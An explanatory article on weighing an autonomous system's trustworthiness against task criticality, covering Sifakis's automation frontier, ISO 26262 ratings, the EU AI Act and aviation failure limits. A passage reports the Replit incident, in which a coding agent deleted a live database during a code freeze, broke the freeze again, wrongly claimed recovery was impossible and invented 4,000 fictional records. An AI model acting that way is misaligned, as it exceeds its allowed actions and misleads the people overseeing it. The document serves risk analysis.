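# Trustworthiness and criticality: deciding how much autonomy a system should be given

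## What trustworthiness and criticality mean for an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts with little or no human supervision. Driverless cars are a familiar example. A newer one is software agents, in which a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, chooses actions and carries them out through other software. Whoever builds, buys or licenses such a system must decide how much it may do on its own, and two properties affect that decision. Trustworthiness is the system's ability to behave as expected even when things go wrong. Criticality is how much harm an error in a given task would cause.

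A shop could use an agent to handle refunds in two ways. In the first, the agent reads the customer's complaint, looks up the order and drafts a refund, which a clerk checks and pays. In the second, the same agent pays the refund itself through the payment system. Suppose the agent gets the amount wrong once in two hundred cases. This error rate is the same in both arrangements because the model and its instructions are the same. When the agent only drafts, a clerk who spots a mistake can correct it in a minute. When the agent pays, the money has gone, and the shop may not find out until it closes its books. The shop could reasonably let the agent draft refunds but not pay them, without changing its opinion of the agent.

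### A property of the system and a property of the task

Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist at the Verimag laboratory in Grenoble who received the Turing Award in 2007, made this comparison the centre of his September 2019 Heidelberg Laureate Forum lecture, *Can We Trust Autonomous Systems?* He said that whether to trust a system with a task depends on how critical the task is and how trustworthy the system is. *Autonomous Systems* (2019), the slides from a talk he gave in Milan two months earlier, defines both criteria.

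In the slides, a trustworthy system is one that behaves as expected despite any kind of mishap. In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, Sifakis and Harel (2022) list the mishaps: design errors, hardware failures, and harmful interaction with people and the physical surroundings, including misuse, attacks and unpredicted events. Meeting this definition takes much more than correct software. An agent that calculates every honest customer's refund correctly but also pays anyone who writes in claiming to be the manager does not meet it. Trustworthiness is also a matter of degree, which engineers express through probabilities, such as the chance of a failure in an hour of operation or the share of time that a system is available.

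Trust, unlike trustworthiness, is an attitude that people hold towards a system. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (2022) points out that people gain and lose trust over time, and this can happen even when the system stays the same. A clerk who has approved five hundred good drafts may come to trust the agent enough to stop reading them, even though the agent has not improved. In *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023) therefore treat trustworthiness as something that an assessor judges against standards, and they warn that a mismatch between trust and the system can have serious consequences. They list eight categories to assess, from functionality and security to usability and ethics, and there is no obvious way to combine them. Reliability is the easiest category to quantify, since it concerns how consistently a system does what it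 should under stated conditions.

Criticality is a property of the task, regardless of who or what performs it. Sifakis's slides define it as the "severity of the impact of an error in the fulfilment of the task", and give driving a car, operating on a patient and controlling a nuclear plant as examples. *Can We Trust Autonomous Systems and Seeing the Classics* (Douglas, 2019), a Computing Community Consortium blog post about the lecture, words the definition slightly differently, as the severity of an error's impact on the fulfilment of the task. Taken literally, this would make the severity of a self-driving car's error depend on whether the passengers still arrive, without counting harm to a pedestrian struck on the way.

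Sifakis evidently meant more than this, because in the lecture he described the most critical tasks as those where failure has a very severe impact on the environment. Safety engineering also uses this wider sense. One standard definition, which Chance and colleagues quote, is that safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for the user and the environment. Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2020), in *Autonomics*, add that the next generation of autonomous systems will endanger people who are neither users nor operators and whom the owner does not control. Criticality has to include harm to these people, such as a stranger whose card the refund agent charges by mistake.

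A task can be critical even if failure would cause no physical harm. Sifakis distinguished safety-critical tasks from mission-critical, security-critical and business-critical ones. He put most web services in a class he called best effort, where the system attempts the task but doesn't guarantee the result. Drafting refunds is close to best effort, but paying them is business-critical, especially if the shop sells expensive goods such as cars.

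### The automation frontier

Sifakis plotted criticality against trustworthiness in a square. Trustworthiness runs along the bottom from 0 (no guarantee) to 1 (full guarantees), and criticality runs up the side from 0 (no risk) to 1 (very severe impact). The diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right is the automation frontier. A system with trustworthiness *t* at a task of criticality *c* may do the task alone if *t* ≥ *c*, which is the region on or below the diagonal. Otherwise, the task stays with a person.

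The slides place familiar jobs on the square. Machines already drive trains, land aircraft, control anti-lock brakes and target advertising, either because the decisions are simple or because failures do little damage. Teaching, nursing, investing and system design, which require understanding the situation well and managing several goals at once, stay with people. A separate slide lists work that people and machines would divide between them: driving a car, brain surgery, diagnosis from medical images and running an electricity grid.

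This graph of trustworthiness against criticality is only a sketch, and Sifakis told his audience that he had scaled both quantities from 0 to 1 for simplicity. A probability of failure and an amount of harm have no common unit, so a trustworthiness of 0.8 is not equivalent to a criticality of 0.8. The diagonal stands in for a table of requirements that sets the maximum acceptable failure rate for each level of danger. Civil aviation works with such requirements. Sifakis cited the best-known figure, about one failure in a billion flight hours, but advised his listeners not to ask how anyone computes it. Nobody has an equivalent figure for refund agents, so the shop has to set its own before it can meaningfully compare an agent's trustworthiness with the criticality of its task.

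The two axes are also not fully independent. Sifakis wrote about the trustworthiness a system can achieve at a particular task, which can change when the task does. Once the refund agent can pay as well as draft, it can send a payment twice because the first attempt timed out, and fraudsters have a new reason to attack it. The riskier job therefore raises *c* and probably lowers *t*.

Sifakis describes two further influences on the frontier. When little is at stake, people put up with an undependable system because it performs well, so nobody minds much when an advertising system guesses wrong. People also demand more of a machine than of a person when a lot is at stake. He observed that a human driver's accident usually has an explanation that others can accept, while a crash involving a Tesla sets off a long public discussion.

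Sifakis called this second influence a bias, and perhaps part of it is. But in his slides he also asks when people should trust machines that make mistakes "and are not accountable for their behavior", and he and Harel see the real danger in replacing responsible, accountable operators with software on a large scale. If accountability is worth having, some extra margin for machines is a defensible policy, and the question is how large to make it.

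A weakness of the picture is that it has no axis for how trustworthy people are at the task. Any task above the diagonal goes to a person, even if people do it badly. A hospital that keeps a job from a machine because *t* is less than *c* may be giving it to a tired doctor who is even less trustworthy. The machine has to be compared separately with the people who do the job now.

Sifakis thinks matching trustworthiness to criticality is enough only for simple automated systems. For complex critical tasks, the abstract of his *Can We Trust Autonomous Systems?* says that society's acceptance of a system will also depend on how harmoniously it works with human operators. He calls this symbiotic autonomy and considers it much harder to achieve than a good display design. People must be able to override the machine safely at the right moment, and the machine must be able to request help while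 a person still has time to understand the problem. Sifakis attributes some well-known aircraft accidents to a mismatch between machines, which hold knowledge as explicit detail, and people, who need a synthesis.

He described remote operation, in which a car that meets a situation it can't handle stops safely and calls an operator, who may be looking after many cars. Similarly, an agent in the shop would pass a doubtful refund to the clerk, along with the order, the complaint and the reason for the doubt.

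### From thermostats to self-driving cars

Sifakis's phrase "simple automated systems" rests on a distinction between automation and autonomy. Sifakis and Harel define autonomy as an agent's capability to achieve a set of coordinated goals without human intervention, adapting to changes in its environment. They break it down into five functions, which a self-driving car runs through in a repeating cycle that may last about a tenth of a second:

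- Perception turns camera images and other signals into recognised things, such as three cars, a pedestrian and a traffic light.
- Reflection builds a model of the surroundings from these, with positions and speeds, and keeps it up to date.
- Goal management selects, from goals such as avoiding collisions, saving fuel and reaching the destination, a set that is compatible at that moment.
- Planning works out the braking, acceleration and steering that serve the selected goals.
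- Knowledge management updates what the system has stored, and can add concepts or goals that it did not have at the start. Sifakis's earlier versions call this function self-adaptation.

A thermostat needs none of the five, because it only compares the temperature it receives with two limits and switches the heater on or off. *Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2018) places three other machines between the thermostat and the car. An airport shuttle train has more to sense, but engineers can still write out the controller that keeps it safe before it runs. A chess-playing robot faces too many positions for that, so it has to plan during the game. A football-playing robot has to plan under time pressure while the other players move. The car deals with a changing number of road users, under traffic rules that are hard to state formally.

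A more autonomous system is not always more dangerous. A shuttle train can kill people, while a chess robot, which is more autonomous, can at worst lose a game. This is why criticality has its own axis, separate from autonomy.

By this account, the refund agent is more like the car than the thermostat, even though it never touches the physical world. It interprets free text, pieces together the details of the order, weighs customer satisfaction against the risk of fraud, and chooses its steps. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) describes chatbots and cars with the same framework. It separates transient goals, which end once achieved, from invariant goals, which are constraints the agent must always respect. Settling this customer's complaint is a transient goal, while never refunding more than the customer paid is an invariant one. Most of the shop's worries concern invariant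 goals.

A machine can take over more or less of a person's work. The usual scale for road vehicles, from the engineering standards body SAE International, has six levels.

| SAE level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | Drives |
| 1 | Assists, for example with cruise control | Drives, with full awareness of the road |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed in some conditions, such as on highways | Remains responsible for the driving |
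| 3 | Drives and watches the road while the system is on | Stands ready to take over on request |
| 4 | Drives itself in limited areas or circumstances | Nothing, within those limits |
| 5 | Drives itself everywhere | Nothing |

The levels specify who does what but not how well, so a level 4 car can be safer or more dangerous than a level 2 car. Sifakis and Harel also object to treating the levels as equal steps that a manufacturer can take one after another. Up to level 2, the driver is in charge and can nearly always switch the assistance off. From level 3, the autopilot is responsible for the driving, and they consider level 3's reliance on human supervision very risky. They see another wide gap between levels 4 and 5, because a level 4 car operates only in far more predictable surroundings.

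Those surroundings are the car's operating domain, the conditions in which the people responsible allow it to act. The domain may specify streets, weather and speed. The shop might confine its agent to orders under 50 euros, less than a month old, from customers with no earlier disputes. This restriction affects both of Sifakis's axes. Fewer strange cases reach the agent, so it is more trustworthy within the domain, and the cap on the amount lowers the criticality. The drawback is that the clerk still has to handle everything else.

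Sifakis's 2018 paper lists four factors in choosing a system's level of autonomy. The first is the required degree of trustworthiness, and the other three are kinds of complexity. Sifakis thought at the time that semi-autonomy was the realistic choice for critical and complex systems, and gave driver-assistance systems as his example.

### Why the two pull against each other

The definitions of trustworthiness and criticality are compatible, and machines have dependably done dangerous jobs, such as landing aircraft, for decades. The conflict comes from the kind of dangerous job that people now want to give machines.

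Engineers largely control the setting in an aircraft or a factory, so they can list beforehand what might go wrong and build a mechanism for each hazard that detects it, contains it and returns the system to a safe state. They can't list every hazard on a public road. Sifakis and Harel cite a US government typology of crashes with 37 cases, many of them hard to analyse because they result from what people or animals happen to do, and a separate study that counted 176 types of hazard for autonomous vehicles. Even a robot that parks customers' cars faces this problem. Harel and colleagues ask whether it would discover a child left on the back seat or a dog under the chassis, and how it would react to somebody running after it and yelling.

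To work in such places, a system must recognise things that nobody can define exactly. Neural networks, programs that learn from examples, are good at this, and Sifakis and Harel called them the best technology available for perception. But engineers verify software by checking it against a written requirement, and no one has a formal requirement stating how a dog looks different from a cat. That is why the network had to learn the difference from pictures. It may nearly always be right, but it comes with no statement of when it will be wrong. Sifakis and Harel mention an autopilot that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light, an error they argue no human would make because people know that traffic lights do not hang in the sky.

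Designers of systems for open surroundings tend to rely on components that are hard to guarantee, and these surroundings are also where bystanders can be hurt. There are many exceptions to this link between unreliability and danger. Writing advertisements, for example, is as open-ended as driving, but a bad advertisement injures nobody. Driving, nursing and surgery, however, are both open-ended and dangerous to get wrong, and they are among the jobs where autonomy promises large benefits.

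In 2019 Sifakis argued that carmakers were handling this badly compared with the aerospace and rail industries. The authorities certify an aircraft as a finished product, he explained, and the maker may not change any of its software or hardware afterward, so manufacturers buy and store enough microprocessors for an estimated fifty years of production. He said in the Heidelberg Laureate Forum lecture that even a toaster comes with a certificate that it will not kill a person who uses it properly. By his account, the makers of self-driving cars certified their own cars, trained networks end to end, from camera image to steering command, and updated critical software as often as every month. They offered the miles they had driven as sufficient evidence, an argument he rejected.

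Sifakis was an engineer who had worked on avionics projects, so his view needs some discounting. He granted that nobody knew how to apply the aircraft methods to self-driving cars, and he proposed a hybrid in which learned perception feeds decision software that engineers can analyse. A car that no independent authority has certified may still be safer than the average driver, but its position on the horizontal axis, *t*, is unknown, so the rule *t* ≥ *c* can't be applied.

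Sifakis's position in 2026 is much the same. He writes that AI agents provide useful services, mainly in digital settings, but that their reliability remains limited and hard to guarantee. Safety-critical systems need failure rates of around one in a hundred million hours, and he holds that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee this. But he no longer thinks behaviour is enough to establish an agent's trustworthiness, and says an assessor must also examine how the agent uses its knowledge to reach a decision. This matters to the shop because an agent that rejects a fraudulent claim for its bad spelling has reached the right result, but will also reject honest customers who spell the same way.

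## Rating the harm that an error can do

Before its refund agent handles any complaints, the shop can work out how much harm the agent could do. Criticality is a property of the task, so rating it doesn't require a record of past performance, but it does require a clear account of what the system is allowed to do and what follows if it does that wrongly. Engineers call this hazard analysis. A hazard is a state of the system and its surroundings that can lead to harm, such as a car drifting towards the next lane.

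Analysts first define the task and the operating domain. They list the ways the system could do the task wrongly and trace each error to its consequences before rating it. The car standard ISO 26262 follows the same order. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) explains that engineers first define the "item", the vehicle function under analysis, and start analyzing hazards once that definition is good enough. A team that doesn't define the task first will argue about how dangerous "the agent" is while some members are thinking of an agent that drafts refunds and others of one that pays them.

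A narrow definition makes the later steps much easier. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) analyses a vehicle that guards roadworks on the hard shoulder of a motorway with no human supervising it. If the vehicle steers a metre or two to the wrong side, it can end up in front of fast traffic. The same error in a closed yard might dent a fence.

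### Finding the errors and their consequences

One way to list errors is to take each function and ask what happens if the system does it too much, too little, too late, in the wrong direction or not at all. Engineers call this a hazard and operability study. In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, written for the US road safety agency, Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) applied this method to a generic system that steers a car to keep it in its lane. One hazard they identified was that the system corrects the steering too little and the car leaves its lane or the road while the system is on. Asking the same questions about the refund agent shows that it could send a refund that is too large, too small or late, send it twice or to the wrong person, or not send it at all.

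A fault tree works backwards from one bad outcome to its causes. For example, the shop pays the same refund twice only if there is a second payment order *and* the duplicate check misses it. The second order can come from a retry after a time-out *or* from a customer who complains by both email and chat. Suppose retries cause a second order in 1 refund out of 1,000, double complaints do so in 2 out of 1,000, and the check misses 1 duplicate in 100. The chance of a double payment is then about (0.001 + 0.002) × 0.01, or 3 in 100,000.

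That multiplication assumes the check works equally well on both kinds of duplicate. If the check compares reference numbers and every retry gets a new number, it misses all the retries, and the chance rises to about 1 in 1,000. Analysts have to write this assumption down when they draw the tree.

Fault trees show how failures combine, but a system can also do harm when nothing in it has failed. Analysts can look for these cases with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. They model the system as control loops, in which a controller sends commands to a process and receives feedback. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to leave it out, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon. For example, even if every component works, the refund agent might pay for a returned laptop too early, before the warehouse has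 opened the box and found a brick in it.

A controller in STPA can also be a person. Becker and colleagues analysed the driver taking back the steering as well as the system's own steering commands. Their study combined STPA with the other methods and produced 5 safety goals for the vehicle, 47 functional safety requirements and 26 additional ones.

Sifakis and Harel object that engineers can't list every danger beforehand in an open environment, and this applies to these methods too. They are right about the causes of errors, but the list of harmful actions is often much shorter. The refund agent can do harm only through the tools the shop has given it, so the shop can go through them and consider the worst use of each, even though nobody can foresee every message that might confuse the agent.

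### How the car industry rates a hazard

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard, in each driving situation, on three scales. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* describes the classes. Severity (S) runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries. Exposure (E) runs from E0, incredible, to E4, high probability. Controllability (C), which refers to control by the driver and not by the car's electronics, runs from C0, controllable in general, to C3, difficult or impossible to control.

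Together the ratings give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with the strictest requirements for D. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a simple rule for combining them. The engineer adds the three class numbers, and a total of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A lower total, or a zero on any scale, means that ordinary quality management (QM) is enough. For hazards of severity S3, the grid in Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?* looks like this:

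| Exposure | C1 (easy to avert) | C2 | C3 (hard or impossible to avert) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 (very low) | QM | QM | A |
| E2 | QM | A | B |
| E3 | A | B | C |
| E4 (high) | B | C | D |

Suppose a lane-centering system steers towards oncoming traffic on a two-lane road. A head-on crash can kill, so the severity is S3, and cars spend much of their time on such roads, so the exposure is E4. If the steering motor is weak and a driver can easily hold the wheel against it, the controllability is C1. The total is 8, and the hazard is rated B. If nobody is at the wheel, the controllability is C3, the total is 10, and the hazard is rated D.

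The steering software is the same in both cars and makes the error equally often, but removing the driver has raised the error's criticality by two levels. *On the Application of ISO 26262* expects this from SAE level 3 upwards, because the person in the car may be unable to take control, for example if they are blind or never learned to drive. Some hazards that needed only ordinary quality management (QM) now need much more. For example, a hazard rated S3, E2 and C1 goes from QM to B.

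Exposure refers to how often the car is in a situation where the error would be dangerous, not how often the error happens. The ASIL therefore doesn't depend on how reliable the system is. It rates criticality, and engineers derive from it how reliable the system has to be.

Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, object that controllability cannot apply directly to a driverless car, since the standard defines it by the driver's timely reactions. They propose grading the car's own fallback instead, from T0 to T3, by how dependably the car can hand over to a backup and reach a safe state in the time available. They also distinguish the fallback that engineers designed from the one a particular scene allows. For example, a truck designed to pull onto the hard shoulder can't do so when another vehicle is blocking the shoulder.

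This is useful evidence about a fallback, but letting it lower the rating would be risky. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazard as if the planned safety mechanisms were absent. Otherwise, the promise of a good fallback would reduce the ASIL, and engineers would then build and test the fallback less strictly.

The ratings also involve a lot of judgement. The engineering software company Synopsys notes that the definitions use words such as "usually" and "likely", and that drivers meet black ice more often in Canada than in Tahiti. SAE issued more explicit guidance in 2015. A fixed operating domain also helps, because a car that may only drive in Tahiti needs no strict requirement for ice. But analysts can misuse the exposure rating by dividing situations too finely. Rain at night near a school is rarer than rain in general, and if they rate every such situation separately, each one looks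 unimportant.

### What makes a software agent's error severe

Injury classes are little help with software agents, whose errors mostly lead to the loss of money, data or privacy. Four features matter more: whether anyone can undo the action, how far the agent's permissions reach, how long the error goes unnoticed, and how many copies of the agent make it. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) add that an agent's errors can accumulate over repeated steps, and that a small error can spread from one agent to others that use its output.

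The last two of the four features multiply the loss. Suppose the refund agent misreads a tax rule and overpays by 10 euros on each of the shop's 40 refunds a day. If somebody checks the payments every evening, the shop loses 400 euros. If nobody notices for 30 days, it loses 12,000 euros. If twenty such shops use the same agent with the same instructions, they lose 240,000 euros in total, because the agent repeats the same error in every shop, whereas twenty clerks are unlikely to all misread the rule in the same way.

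An incident from July 2025 illustrates these features. Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code from plain-language instructions. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a code freeze, when it was not supposed to change anything. Most of the details come from Lemkin's own posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion.

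The deletion turned out to be reversible, although the agent had said that restoring the database was impossible because every version was gone. The AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reproduces an article from The Register, which reports that Lemkin tried the rollback function anyway and it worked. The Stack found that Replit's introductory documentation already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. An undo function helps little if the person who needs it believes it won't work. Before the shop counts refunds as reversible, it should try to recover one rather than rely on the agent's answer about whether it can.

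The agent's permissions were too broad. Masad wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the live production database, and that this should never be possible. The harm an agent can do from a test environment depends on what the credentials there give access to, though people often assume the environment is harmless because of its name. The freeze did not stop the agent either, and Lemkin wrote that users had no way to enforce one and that the agent broke it again seconds after he had posted this. Telling an agent not to touch something leaves its permissions in place, so an analyst should rate the agent as if it might ignore the instruction.

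The missing database was hard to overlook, so its loss was detected quickly. Lemkin also reported an error that would have been easier to miss, in which the agent filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. Invented records can stay mixed with real ones for months while a company sends letters and makes decisions based on them. Judged by how hard the errors are to detect, the fictional records may have been more serious than the missing database, though they attracted less attention.

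Every other Replit customer whose development agent could reach live data faced the same hazard as Lemkin. Replit responded by changing its platform to separate development and production databases automatically.

An error's rating should reflect its worst credible outcome. A common mistake is to rate the typical outcome, or the one that happened. Lemkin got his data back, but this error should not be rated as minor, because the same deletion could have happened with no working backup. For the refund agent, a typical error is refunding a few euros too much. A much worse one is that a customer discovers a phrase that makes the agent refund orders nobody placed, and shares it online on a Friday evening.

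Analysts should count an outcome as credible only if they can describe, step by step, how it could arise from existing conditions. If they include every disaster they can imagine, all errors end up in the top class and the rating no longer helps anyone choose between them.

### How European law classifies systems

The AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, also rates systems without measuring how reliable they are. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) describes four classes. The law bans some practices, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, requires openness where people might be misled (for example, into thinking a chatbot is a person), and leaves everything else unregulated.

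A system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. It can also be high-risk if its use is on a list that covers eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. For the listed uses, the intended purpose is the "only relevant determinant", according to the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), so how often a system misjudges loan applicants, for example, does not affect its class.

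Paying refunds isn't on the list, but judging whether a person is creditworthy is. If the shop let its agent score customers' finances to decide who may pay in instalments, the same software would become high-risk. The shop might then take on the legal duties of a provider, because it had changed the system's purpose. A clause in the terms of service that excludes high-risk uses doesn't keep a system out of this class if the marketing promotes those uses, because the European Commission also looks at advertising and technical documents.

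Adding a human doesn't change a tool's class. This rule addresses another common mistake, which is to call a tool "advisory" when people nearly always follow its advice. The law exempts some tools that only prepare a human assessment, for instance by finding the relevant legal provisions. But the European Commission considers that a tool plays a decisive role, and so doesn't qualify, if it recommends a particular outcome for a particular case. The Commission also judges an agent made of several linked parts as a whole, so a company can't avoid the class by dividing a decision into steps that look harmless.

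This is stricter than ISO 26262, which lowers the rating when a driver can avert the harm. The difference makes sense because a driver can feel the car pull to one side, while a clerk reading a plausible draft may get no direct warning of an error. The refund agent's drafts are specific recommendations because they name an amount. If the clerk approves them without reading, an error costs as much as if the agent had paid by itself. The shop should give drafting the same rating as paying until it has evidence that its clerks catch mistakes.

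As of December 2026, the duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The first prohibitions have applied since February 2025.

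When systems are classified by use, a company can't get a lower class by presenting flattering test results. But a closed list misses dangerous uses outside its eight areas. Writing software is not one of those areas, so a general coding agent that can erase a company's customer records would not normally count as high-risk. The legal class determines a company's duties, but the company still needs its own rating of the harm.

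### Can a rating grid be trusted?

Many organisations rate risks with a matrix that has likelihood on one side and severity on the other. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. He calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. He also found that a matrix can do worse than choosing at random when severe events are rare and mild ones are frequent. This is a serious objection because the errors of most systems roughly follow that pattern.

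The trouble comes from putting a range of values into one class, and it affects the car standard too. In the standard's guidance, E4 covers situations that make up more than 10% of driving time, and E3 those between 1% and 10%. C3 means that more than 10% of drivers would fail to avert the harm. Now take two potentially fatal steering faults:

- The first is dangerous during 11% of driving time, and 11% of drivers would fail to avert the harm. It rates D.
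- The second is dangerous during 9% of driving time, and 90% of drivers would fail. It rates C.

If each fault occurs at a random moment, the first does harm in about 1.2% of cases (0.11 × 0.11) and the second in about 8.1% (0.09 × 0.9). The second fault has the lower rating but is nearly seven times as likely to hurt someone.

Defenders of matrices reply that matrices are meant for sorting hazards when good numbers are missing, and that the alternative is often one person's unrecorded opinion. Better scales also limit how wrong the rankings can be. *Improving Risk Matrices* (E. S. Levine, 2012) recommends logarithmic scales, in which each class covers the same multiple, such as a factor of ten. The car standard's exposure and controllability classes are roughly logarithmic, so adding the class numbers roughly multiplies the probabilities. A D can therefore wrongly outrank a C, as in the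 example, but not a B of the same severity. A fatal fault that rates D does harm at least 1% of the time, and one that rates B does harm at most 1% of the time.

The reply is convincing for large differences but weak for small ones. A company can reasonably use a grid to separate paying refunds from drafting them, but it shouldn't spend its safety budget on a D before a C without looking at the figures behind them. *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes that ISO 26262 leaves the probability and severity of harm implicit in its levels. A B can stand for a common danger that drivers easily avert or for a rare one that nobody can, and the two call for different remedies. Anyone using the rating therefore needs the three separate scores and the reasons for them, as well as the letter.

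## Setting the failure rate that a task can tolerate

After an analyst has rated the harm of each error, those responsible still have to set its tolerable failure rate, the highest frequency they will accept per hour, mile or task. Without this limit, nobody can say whether a test result of one mistake in 5,000 tasks is good enough.

### Expected loss and its limits

The simplest method defines risk as probability multiplied by severity. Suppose a retailer has an agent that does 100,000 tasks a year, and the retailer accepts an expected loss of $1,000 a year from its errors. That allows an expected loss of one cent per task. Dividing one cent by the cost of an error gives the highest tolerable probability of that error per task.

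| Error | Cost | Calculation | Tolerable rate | Frequency at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund | $50 | 0.01 ÷ 50 | 2 in 10,000 tasks | About 20 a year |
| Deleted customer database | $500,000 | 0.01 ÷ 500,000 | 2 in 100 million tasks | About one in 500 years |

Each row allots the whole $1,000 to one kind of error. If an agent can make both errors, the owner has to divide the $1,000 between them, and an even split halves both tolerable rates. An agent with more ways of causing a loss must therefore fail less often in each of them.

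The calculation treats 20 wrong refunds a year and one deletion in 500 years as equally bad because both cost an average of $1,000 a year. That is reasonable if the retailer can absorb a $500,000 loss. But if it has only $300,000 in reserve, the deletion would put it out of business, leaving no later years to average the loss over.

A wrong estimate also does more damage when the event is ruinous. If wrong refunds are ten times as frequent as the owner believed, they cost $10,000 a year, and the owner will soon notice it in the accounts. If deletions are ten times as likely as the owner believed, the chance of losing the business within ten years is 18% instead of 2%, and the owner will probably get no warning.

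An owner in this position needs a separate limit on the chance of ruin. An owner who accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing the business each year can allow at most one deletion per billion tasks, which is 20 times stricter than the limit from expected loss. Insurance can relax this limit by spreading the loss over many retailers. It works less well if they all use the same agent, since one faulty update could delete all their databases in the same week.

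An estimate of expected loss also omits any losses that nobody thought to count. The customers whose records disappear lose something too, and the owner can't accept that loss on their behalf.

### Limits for each class of severity

Aviation regulators sort failures into classes by their effects and set a maximum probability for each class, rather than putting a price on each accident. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large aircraft, gives these limits as average probabilities per flight hour.

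The table below compares them with the levels of IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Its four safety integrity levels (SILs) apply to equipment such as emergency shutdown systems in chemical plants. The rates shown are for safety functions that operate continuously or often.

| Highest failure rate | Aviation class with this limit | IEC 61508 level with this limit |
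|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | Minor: physical discomfort for passengers | None |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | Major: physical distress, possibly injuries | SIL 1 |
| 1 in 1 million hours | None | SIL 2 |
| 1 in 10 million hours | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | SIL 3 |
| 1 in 100 million hours | None | SIL 4 |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | Catastrophic: multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | None |

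The permitted failure rate falls by a factor of a hundred from one aviation class to the next. In terms of expected loss, this treats a failure in each class as about a hundred times as bad as a failure in the class before.

The figure of one failure in a billion flight hours has a simple origin. British regulators derived it from three assumptions while they were certifying Concorde:

1. Severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours.
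2. About 10% of them came from the aircraft's systems, so such accidents should happen at most once in 10 million hours.
3. An aircraft has no more than 100 system failures that could be catastrophic. Sharing the allowance equally among them gives each one failure in a billion hours.

The regulators used the number 100 because they did not want to add up the probabilities of every hazard on the aircraft. *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, an older European version of the guidance, says the number is assumed "arbitrarily". It also says that new designs should not have more accidents caused by their systems than existing aircraft had. The famous figure is therefore the rate of such accidents on existing aircraft, divided by 100.

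Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in total. A failure at the limit of once in a billion hours would probably never occur in that fleet, since the expected number is 0.09. But if all 100 possible catastrophic failures were exactly at the limit, the expected total would be 9. The FAA says the limits are not its goals or expectations for accident rates, and it has kept them because safety in service has been acceptable.

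The FAA also says that no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is. A calculated rate of one in a billion is not enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen. The numerical limits apply to causes that engineers can treat statistically, such as parts that wear out. Complex systems may be impossible to test exhaustively for design mistakes, so for these the FAA instead accepts a disciplined development process that becomes stricter as the possible harm grows.

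Borrowing the billion-hour figure for a software agent is therefore misleading. Most of an agent's errors come from how it interprets a request, and they recur whenever a similar request arrives. The method used to derive the figure is more useful than the figure itself. The retailer can start from its current losses, decide what share the agent may cause, and divide that share among the harmful things the agent can do.

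IEC 61508 adds a way to divide a limit between a system and its safeguard. When a safety function rarely has to act, the standard limits the probability that it fails when needed: below 1 in 10 for safety integrity level (SIL) 1, 1 in 100 for SIL 2, 1 in 1,000 for SIL 3 and 1 in 10,000 for SIL 4. Suppose the pressure in a boiler rises dangerously once in ten years, and the owner will tolerate an explosion once in 20,000 years. The shutdown valve may fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed, which requires SIL 3.

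The retailer can reason the same way. If the agent tries to delete the database once in 10 million tasks and the limit is one deletion in a billion tasks, the safeguard that blocks these attempts can fail at most once in 100 attempts. This holds only if the safeguard works as well on the agent's attempts as on any others.

### Doing at least as well as a person

Other targets use human performance as the baseline. In 2017 Germany's ethics commission on automated driving said that authorities should license automated cars only if the cars are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. It called this a positive balance of risks, though engineers now usually say "positive risk balance". Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles aimed at making automated cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and roads safer overall.

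A careful and competent driver is a harder standard to meet than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. If impaired drivers cover 5% of all miles and crash ten times as often as everyone else, the average crash rate is 45% higher than that of unimpaired drivers. A self-driving car would then have to crash about 31% less often than average to match unimpaired drivers.

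A system with a positive balance can also harm people who would otherwise have been safe. A car that prevents 100 deaths among drunk drivers but causes 50 among pedestrians reduces total deaths, but few people would call that fair to pedestrians, so an assessor has to consider who is harmed as well as how many.

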